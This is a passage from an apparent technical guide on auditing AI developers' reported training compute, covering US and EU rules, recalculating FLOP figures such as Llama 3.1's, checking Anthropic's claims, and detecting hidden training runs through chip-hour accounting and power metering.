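For a time, the US government planned to collect some of the missing information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing or planning powerful general-purpose models (AGORA, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The companies would have to report their current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary set other limits, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

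The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines linked by fast networks within a single data centre. At that speed, a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training is slower, but a cluster of this size could still complete a run above the model threshold within months.

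The cluster reports would have been more useful than the model reports to an auditor checking whether records were complete. The cluster reports would still have had gaps, because a developer could split a run between sites that were each below the threshold. The duty was only to report, and no outside auditor had to check the reports.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's AI policies among his achievements. California and New York have since adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for models, but neither state's law requires a list of clusters.

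### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Its second title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

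1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
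4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. A company that lied about its compliance might still face consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break public promises, as Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out. Nobody has yet tested this, and Cato asks which body would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and whether a clean audit would protect the company from legal action.

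At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December may therefore have to plan the work for a month before the minimum standards exist. The committee could also meet before the auditor has had time to test anything against them.

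The accord lets the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no qualifications for auditors and no common method of testing, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The commitments The Tribune quotes do not specify which records the auditor may see, how long the company must keep them, or how often audits must take place. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no stated duty to publish anything or to send the findings to the government. The accord promises to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the public may learn only what each company decides to release.

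The controls in the first layer operate during training, so the wording gives an auditor good grounds to ask for training records. It does not cover total compute or the origin of the training data, so a company could pass an audit under the accord without the auditor testing its claim to have used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Outsiders know even less about a separate, voluntary federal framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, because the administration has kept it confidential. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. Until it is public, an outside auditor cannot tell which records it requires developers to produce.

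### Audit provisions in Congress

The most detailed federal audit proposal of 2026 is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their safety plans. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and a developer that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify the auditing organisations.

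This would be a much stronger duty than anything in the state laws, but the draft would also put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Trahan said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The audit duty would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so developers could have neither a state nor a federal duty if it expired before the block on state laws ended.

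The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo (2026), *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), contains the safety rules and would still require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

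Congress has not passed any of these audit provisions. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Records to secure from the first day of a run

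Current rules let developers decide whether to keep most of the underlying records, so the auditor should agree with the developer on a list of records to keep before training starts. In the table below, "part" means the developer must write a description or a total but need not keep the record behind it. The job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to workloads, and a data manifest is a list of every file used in a run. The retention periods are suggested minimums, since no current rule sets one for these records.

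| Record | What it should contain | Keep for | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Every chip, owned or rented, with its serial number, location, and dates of arrival and removal | 10 years | No | No | No |
| Job scheduler logs | Every job, including failed and cancelled ones, with its start, end, chips and user account | 10 years | Part: total compute and training time | No | No |
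| Data manifests | Each file's fingerprint, origin, filters, and place in the run | 10 years | Part: origin, filtering and amount | Part: a public summary, under a separate law, AB 2013 | No |
| Checkpoints | Weights, training state, update number and fingerprint | All until the audit ends, then a selection for 5 years | No | No | No |
| Configuration changes | Code version, settings and seed, with who changed them and when | 10 years | Part: methods and main design choices | No | No |
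| Approvals | Planned compute, and who approved the start, any restarts and the release, on what evidence | 10 years | No | Part: how risk reviews feed into release decisions | Part: how risk reviews feed into release decisions |

The White House Accord does not require any of these records by name. A ten-year retention period would match the EU's period for technical documentation. It should start when the model is released, or when the training run ends if the developer never releases the model. A shorter period could make claims about helper models harder to check, because a developer may train a new model on text that an older one wrote years before.

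Checkpoints need a different rule because of their size. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, including the training state. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 14 terabytes, and 24 checkpoints would take up 336 terabytes. The developer should keep all of them until the auditor has finished, since nobody can re-run a segment of training from a deleted checkpoint. After that, it could keep only those from the start and end of each training stage and any the auditor tested. It should keep the fingerprints of the deleted checkpoints for the full ten years, since they take up almost no space.

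The developer should also give the auditor a fingerprint of each day's logs on the same day. If it waits until the end of a 70-day run, its staff have up to 70 days to rewrite the early entries. A large developer can commit itself to keeping the records on this list by including them in its published safety framework. It would then risk a penalty in California, and from January in New York, if it stopped keeping them.

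## Recalculating a reported compute figure

Once the records are secure, an auditor can recalculate the developer's figure for training compute in two standard ways. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of text that passed through it, and the other from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two calculations use different records, so a developer that falsified one set would have to falsify the other to match.

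Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an older model it released in 2024, for outsiders to do both calculations.

### Counting from the model

For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is:

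6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The paper states the same total. An auditor inside Meta would calculate the token count from the training log instead of taking it from a paper, multiplying the number of updates by the tokens in each one. Meta used about 4 million tokens per update at first, then 8 million, and 16 million after the first 2.87 trillion tokens. At those sizes, the log should contain about 1.15 million updates.

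The formula needs the number of tokens processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed model whose developer ran 61 billion tokens through it 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. An auditor who took the token count from the list of data files would get a figure 164 times too low.

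Sparse models cause an error in the other direction. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its weights on each token, so the formula should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 31 times the correct figure and well over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

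The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage. For a standard dense model, attention increases the formula's result by a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent a token). Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent for passages of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, and about 67 percent for the longest passages, of 131,072 tokens. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines compares the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This is probably a mistake, because any large model would pass that test at any passage length.

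### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieved. Meta trained Llama on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for which the Commission uses a peak of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second. Meta's model card, a summary published with the model, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B version, according to the copy in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. The paper reports 400 teraFLOP per second per chip for the configuration with 16,384 chips, or about 40 percent of the peak. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the total is:

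(3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the weakest part of this calculation. If an auditor guessed 50 percent, the same chip-hours would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 30 percent would give 3.3 × 10^25. Meta's own figure is not independent evidence, because it is "model FLOPs utilisation", which engineers calculate by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the number the chips could have done in that time. Multiplying by it mostly returns the model-based count, so the chip-hours are the only new information. To get an independent figure, the auditor would have to run part of the training on the same kind of chips and time it.

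One of the Commission's examples shows how far off an estimate can be when utilisation is guessed. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the model formula to give the same answer, the developer would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran well below 50 percent utilisation or spent much of the time on other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

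A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 teraFLOP per second. If a developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, an auditor who applied that 40 percent to the 16-bit figure would report about half the true total. The configuration files should show which format the developer used at each stage.

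Both formulas are inaccurate for reinforcement learning. The model writes attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per weight per token, and only the attempts used for updates need the full six. Writing also tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If the chips ran at 10 percent utilisation while writing and the auditor assumed 40 percent, the hardware formula would overstate the compute used for writing fourfold. The auditor should calculate reinforcement learning compute separately, from the number of tokens written and the number trained on.

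### Tracing the gap for Llama 3.1

The hardware figure for Llama is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16 percent, higher than the model figure. To trace the gap, the auditor can convert the model figure into chip-hours, because the scheduler logs record time rather than operations. At 400 teraFLOP per second, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 26.3 million chip-hours, which leaves about 4.5 million chip-hours to explain.

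| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens at 400 teraFLOP per second | 26.3 |
| Interruptions, at 10 percent of the reported time | 3.1 |
| Training on long passages, 800 billion tokens at 380 teraFLOP per second | 1.4 |
| Total | 30.8 |
| Reported on the model card | 30.84 |

Interruptions are the largest item. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 of them in one 54-day period, with the chips doing useful training more than 90 percent of the time. If interruptions took up the full remaining 10 percent, each would have stopped training for about 17 minutes on average. That is plausible, since software handled nearly all of them automatically. The auditor could check the average against the start and end times in the scheduler logs.

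The close match in the table is partly luck. Meta says "more than" 90 percent, so the interruptions may have taken less time. The estimate for long passages leaves out attention, which would add to it. It is also not completely clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion. If they do, about 1.4 million chip-hours are still unexplained, and the auditor would look for other jobs charged to the same project, such as tests, trial runs or the later training that turned Llama into a chatbot.

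Meta's engineers often save memory in training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, but the paper says they did not need to for passages of 8,192 tokens. The auditor can therefore rule out this extra computation as a cause of the gap in the main stage.

Redoing the developer's sums is also worthwhile. The model card's chip-hours for Meta's three models add up to the stated total of 39.3 million. But the paper attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions to faulty chips, while its own counts, 148 out of 419, give 35.3 percent. This error doesn't affect the compute figure, but a similar one in a table of chip-hours could.

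### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect records, two honest auditors can get different totals if they disagree about what counts as training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers checking whether a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, is shorter and covers fewer cases.

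| Kind of compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training text that is not public | Counts, including text later discarded | Not addressed |
| Writing training text that is public | Left out | Not addressed |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | Left out | Not addressed |
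| Training a separate model to grade attempts | Left out | Not addressed |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Left out | Not addressed |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out |
| Models combined into this one | Counts | Counts if the developer then trains them further as one model |
| Low-precision operations | Count the same as others | Count the same as others |

Neither document covers updates lost in a crash. These updates did not affect the final weights, so leaving them out seems consistent with both documents, though the auditor should record how many there were.

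The rule on larger models leaves a big gap. A developer could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model it never releases, then train a small model to imitate it. Only the compute the large model used to generate the training text would count toward the small model's total. An auditor should report such a large model separately, because a reader who saw only the small model's figure could badly misjudge how much compute its abilities depended on.

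Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Llama's two figures would fit within this margin. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold, and still be within the margin. It could be sure of being under the threshold only if its estimate were below about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin exists partly because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends. Once a run is over and the logs are complete, an auditor can reasonably ask for a much smaller margin of error, especially when the figure is close to a threshold.

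The Frontier Model Forum lets developers simplify the compute calculation, for example by ignoring minor parts of the model, as long as all the simplifications together change the total by less than 5 percent. This allowance does not cover a wrong token count or a missing training stage.

### How the rules can move a total across a threshold

Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP. The model uses 200 billion parameters per token. A helper model that uses 400 billion parameters per token wrote some of the training text. The helper wrote 12.5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept 5 trillion of them. The developer also abandoned one version of the model partway through training.

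| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 60 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 60 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing 20 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 0.8 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
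| Helper model writing 12.5 trillion tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned version, trained on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^26 |

The claim is true if the total covers only the model's own training, even with every attempt included. Under the Commission's rules, the helper's text counts and the abandoned version doesn't, so the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the claim is false. That total exceeds the threshold only because it includes text the developer discarded. If the developer counted only the 5 trillion tokens it kept, the helper would add 0.4 × 10^25 and the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

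A developer close to a threshold therefore has a reason to describe work as failed. If the final run started from the weights of the abandoned version, the compute used to train those weights belongs in the total, because the Commission counts the training of any weights a developer reuses. The auditor should check that the final run's first checkpoint contains randomly initialized weights, not weights from an earlier run.

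### Checking the figure against outside records

So far the evidence has come mostly from the developer's own files. Bills, purchase records and electricity readings come at least partly from other companies. None of them measures FLOP, so the auditor should compare everything in chip-hours and convert to FLOP only at the end. A sensible order is:

1. Agree on the stages to include and the counting rules before anyone sees a total.
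2. Take the active parameters from the configuration files and the tokens from the training logs, and calculate the FLOP for each stage.
3. Add up the chip-hours of every related job in the scheduler logs, including those that crashed, and explain any difference from step 2.
4. Compare those chip-hours with cloud bills for rented chips, and with purchase and delivery records for owned ones.
5. Compare them with electricity readings for the same buildings and dates.
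6. Convert whatever remains unexplained into FLOP, and judge whether it is material.

The auditor should get the bills directly from the cloud company, since the developer could alter its own copies. Cloud customers often pay for chips they have reserved, whether or not they use them, so the bill will usually show more hours than the scheduler. If the bill shows fewer hours, the problem is more serious, because either some of the chips came from somewhere else or one of the records is wrong.

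Purchase records set an upper limit on the number of chips a run could have used. Meta's cluster held about 24,000 chips, and the Llama run used up to about 16,000. Delivery notes for the cluster would confirm that Meta had enough chips for the run, but would not show how the other 8,000 or so were used. That question belongs to the search for unreported runs.

Electricity use is a cruder check. Each of Meta's chips can draw up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would use at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. The building's meter would also include cooling and the rest of the servers. A chip may draw similar amounts of power at 30 and 40 percent utilisation, so a meter reading can support the number of chip-hours but is weak evidence of the FLOP. Meter readings can also help to date interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts when a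 whole job starts, stops or pauses to save a checkpoint.

The auditor needs actual readings of energy use, because Meta seems to have calculated the carbon emissions in its model card, such as the 8,930 tons for the 405B version, from the chip-hours. Dividing each model's emissions by its chip-hours times 700 watts gives almost the same number for all three models, about 0.41 tons per megawatt-hour. If the chip-hours were wrong, the emissions would therefore be wrong in the same way.

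### Anthropic's claim to have used less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates are too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same two claims. Many of the models took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

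The claim is easier to audit than it looks because it covers only "most" models. The auditor would list every Claude model released in 2026, agree with Anthropic on which versions count separately, and start with the smallest. If more than half are clearly below the threshold, the auditor doesn't need to determine whether the models close to it are below it too.

An auditor may not need to know the utilisation to show that a model used less than 10^26 operations. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would take about 28 million hours to perform that many. If all the training jobs for a model together used fewer H100 hours than that, the total must be below 10^26, however efficient the engineers were. For 8-bit training the limit is about 14 million hours, and other types of chip have their own limits. The auditor would need complete scheduler logs, an inventory of the chips and the configuration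 files. Only models above these limits would require the full calculation.

Anthropic's figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, but the auditor would still have to ask about text written by other Claude models and about any larger parent model. The auditor should also check for shared pretraining. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. One possible explanation is that all three were built on the same pretrained weights. If Anthropic did this in 2026, each model's total should include all the compute used for the shared pretraining. Records of which checkpoint each model started from would show whether it did.

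To test the statement about public estimates, the auditor would collect the estimates that outsiders published before 4 December, note what each one counted, and recalculate Anthropic's figures on the same basis. If an outsider included synthetic data and Anthropic did not, the outsider's number could be higher without being wrong. The auditor, not Anthropic, should choose which estimates to include.

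Anthropic could benefit from reporting a low figure, since a model below the threshold is exempt from some legal duties. But according to IT之家, McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This makes a deliberate understatement somewhat less likely, but an auditor would still need the same records to check the claim. Anthropic also believes that publishing compute figures would hurt it competitively, so an auditor might publicly confirm only that a model was below 10^26 and keep the exact number confidential.

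### Anthropic's claim that 6 percent went to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power and said that outside evaluators would monitor such measures. Between 13 and 20 July, 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The share was 12 percent for research compute directed by AI agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

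An auditor can check these percentages against each other. If agents directed more than half of all research compute, 12 percent of their share would be more than 6 percent of the total. The auditor should therefore find in the scheduler logs that agents directed no more than half, allowing for rounding. This assumes that Anthropic measured both percentages over the same week and the same pool of compute.

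To test the 6 percent figure, the auditor would need that week's scheduler logs for every research cluster, including the labels that mark each job as safety work or something else and a history of changes to those labels. The auditor would check the logged total against the chip inventory, since leaving out a large training run would raise the safety share. Then the auditor would read the code and project notes for the largest jobs and a random sample of the rest, and classify each job without looking at Anthropic's label.

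Small labelling errors can greatly change the reported share. Suppose the clusters ran for a million chip-hours and Anthropic labelled 60,000 of them, or 6 percent, as safety work. If it had wrongly given that label to 1 percent of the other work, about 9,400 of the 60,000 hours would not be safety work, and the true share would be 5.1 percent.

Many jobs will also be hard to classify. An evaluation that finds dangerous behaviour may show engineers how to make the model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard for limits on the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities work than miss capabilities work, and they want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects. An auditor could calculate and report the share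 under both Anthropic's definition and a strict one such as theirs. If the results were 6 and 3 percent, readers would learn that the answer depends mostly on the definition.

A single week is also a small sample. The share would drop in a week when a large pretraining run used most of the chips, and rise in a gap between runs, even if the safety teams did the same work. Since Anthropic chose the week, the auditor should pick several others at random and repeat the calculation. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so a confirmed 6 percent would not show what share of the company's researchers or budget goes to safety.

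## Checking for compute that was not reported

An auditor who has confirmed the compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B doesn't know what the other 8,000 or so chips in Meta's cluster were used for. If the run used all of its 16,384 chips throughout, its 30.84 million chip-hours took about 78 days, and the other chips could have supplied another 15.1 million in that time. Meta's model card lists 8.5 million chip-hours for the two smaller Llama models. Even if Meta trained both on the other chips during those 78 days, about 6.6 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for. That is enough for 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, or 1.4 × 10^25 at 60 percent, which exceeds the threshold.

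Nothing suggests that Meta hid a run, and the EU's threshold did not yet apply. But the same reasoning, known as compute accounting, is the main way to look for unreported training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data centre's operator keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier test the register, and then argue that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Like Scher and Thiergart, many researchers in this area had in mind governments that want to check on each other, so their methods often assume a more determined cheat than a company auditor is likely to meet.

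### How much room a hidden run needs

The accounting has four steps:

1. List every chip that the developer owns or rents, with its type and the dates it was available.
2. Calculate the most that those chips could have done in the period.
3. Match their chip-hours to the workloads that the developer has declared.
4. Work out whether the remaining hours could hold a run above the threshold.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the 16-bit speed of an H100. In 90 days they supply 216 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, the most they could have done is:

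100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 percent of that. At 60 percent utilisation the chips could have done 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same run would take 21 percent.

| Utilisation of the hidden run | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Share of the 90 days | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Share of the 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69 million | 32% | 6.9 million | 3.2% |
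| 60% | 46 million | 21% | 4.6 million | 2.1% |
| 100% | 28 million | 13% | 2.8 million | 1.3% |

The auditor cannot know how efficient a hidden run was, so the calculation must assume an efficient one. If a quarter of the chip-hours are unexplained, an auditor who assumes 40 percent utilisation will conclude that a run of 10^26 operations could not fit. At 60 percent, it would fit with capacity left over. The last row of the table gives a limit that holds at any efficiency. The figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit training would roughly halve every share.

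The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much harder to check. At 60 percent utilisation, the auditor can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP after accounting for 79 percent of the chip-hours, but needs to account for 98 percent to rule out a run of 10^25. Ordinary breakdowns can take up more than the remaining 2 percent. Interruptions may have taken up to a tenth of Meta's hours, and a tenth of the hours in this example could be enough for a run of almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor checking against the EU's threshold would therefore need evidence that the chips were down during the reported interruptions.

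### Testing the developer's account of its chip-hours

A developer could also hide a run inside a declared one, by claiming that the declared run was slower than it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with this by giving credit only for the hours that an efficient run would have needed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) the formula is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

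The auditor deliberately assumes a high utilisation. Suppose the developer declares a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and says it took 56 million chip-hours, which implies 40 percent utilisation. At 60 percent, the same run would have taken 37 million. The auditor accepts 37 million and asks for evidence of how the other 19 million were used.

An account of the whole 90 days might look like this, in millions of chip-hours:

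| Use of the chips | Developer's figure | Accepted by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 95 | 80 |
| Declared training run | 56 | 37 |
| Research experiments | 40 | 34 |
| Idle or under repair | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 206 | 163 |
| Unexplained, out of 216 | 10 | 53 |

The unexplained hours could have supplied a run with at most 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the developer's figures, but 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the auditor's. The auditor therefore cannot yet rule out an unreported run above 10^26 FLOP.

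This doesn't mean there was one. The auditor might time a segment of the declared run on the same chips, after checking that nobody had slowed the code down for the test. If it does run at 40 percent, that explains the 19 million hours and leaves 34 million, enough for 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then passes at the higher threshold but is far from passing at the lower one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes a method that avoids guessing the utilisation. The auditor counts an hour as explained only if outside sensors recorded the pattern of power use or network traffic expected from a workload the auditor has checked. The method requires much better sensor data than most auditors could get today.

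### Adding up sites and quarters

A developer can pass this test every quarter and still complete a large run by spreading it over several quarters. In one quarter, 34 million unexplained hours are too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but two such quarters in a row could supply almost 1.5 × 10^26. The auditor therefore has to add up the unexplained hours over the longest period a run could last, including any pauses. Ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP over a whole year, at 60 percent utilisation, requires the unexplained share to average less than about 5.3 percent. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about half a percent.

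The same applies to sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each have the capacity of the one in the example. Training across distant sites is less convenient, but Scher and Thiergart expect that anyone breaking a ban on large runs would spread the work out, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring. They suggest that an auditor could worry less about a group of chips after confirming that it is wired with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to everything else. A group of, say, 128 chips wired this way can still serve text to users but can't efficiently take part in a large shared run.

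The inventory should also record the dates when the developer had each chip. A list of the chips present on the last day of the quarter would miss 20,000 that the developer had rented for only the first two months. A chip that moves between sites should keep one serial number and be listed at only one site at a time. Otherwise, the developer could use the same idle chips to explain missing hours at two sites.

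### Comparing the sources of evidence

To test the developer's account, the auditor needs evidence that the developer's staff did not write. The four main kinds of evidence differ in how much they reveal and in who could falsify them.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the auditor has to trust | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | The cloud company | Companies already keep the records |
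| Power measurements | When chips were working, and perhaps whether they were training | Whoever installs and guards the sensors | Tests on individual chips and simulated data centres |
| Logs made by the chip | Which model's weights were in the chip's memory | The chipmaker, and the checks for tampering | Designs |
| Network taps | A fingerprint of everything that entered or left | The auditor's own equipment, and the guards at the site | Designs and a software simulation |

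For rented chips, the cloud company's records are the obvious place to start, because customers cannot easily alter them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such an audit could work for enforcing US export controls, and the steps would be much the same for checking a developer's claim. The cloud company would gather its allocation logs, bills and usage data for each customer. It would calculate the customer's FLOP with the hardware formula, then check the sum of all jobs against the hours it billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals to the government or an accredited auditor.

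If the cloud company can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald let it assume a default value. That is reasonable for a rough total, but an auditor looking for a hidden run should assume a high figure instead, for the reason given above. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated customer could get around it, for example by dividing its work among several cloud companies. To catch this, they think the companies would probably need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The medium rating is their judgement, since nobody has tried such audits yet.

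*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and counts cloud records among the few that are ready to use. But these records do not cover chips that a developer keeps on its own premises. They are also less independent when the developer is also the cloud company, as Google is. For such a company, the auditor would have to rely more on physical measurements.

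### Detecting training from power use

During training, chips repeat the same cycle for every batch of data, so their power draw tends to rise and fall regularly. A power meter might show that chips the developer reported as idle or serving users were actually training. In the example above, this would help check the reported 95 million hours of serving and 15 million hours of idleness and repair.

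A meter's usefulness depends on how often it flags other work as training. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since reported some, though for simulated data centres. Its method tracks the rhythm of training even as it drifts, and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator does not try to hide training, the method detects at least 96 percent of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If that rate applied to each five minutes of readings, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day.

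Longer observation makes disguised training easier to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the detection method caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, an auditor who tested 100 honest sites once a day would have to investigate a false alarm about every ten days, which seems manageable.

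In small-scale training, Kimpson and colleagues also found that the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 percent. If this held for large models, a developer who wanted the equivalent of an ordinary run of 46 million chip-hours would need 89 to 170 million. A run that size is much harder to fit into the unexplained hours, so metering and accounting work better together than either does alone.

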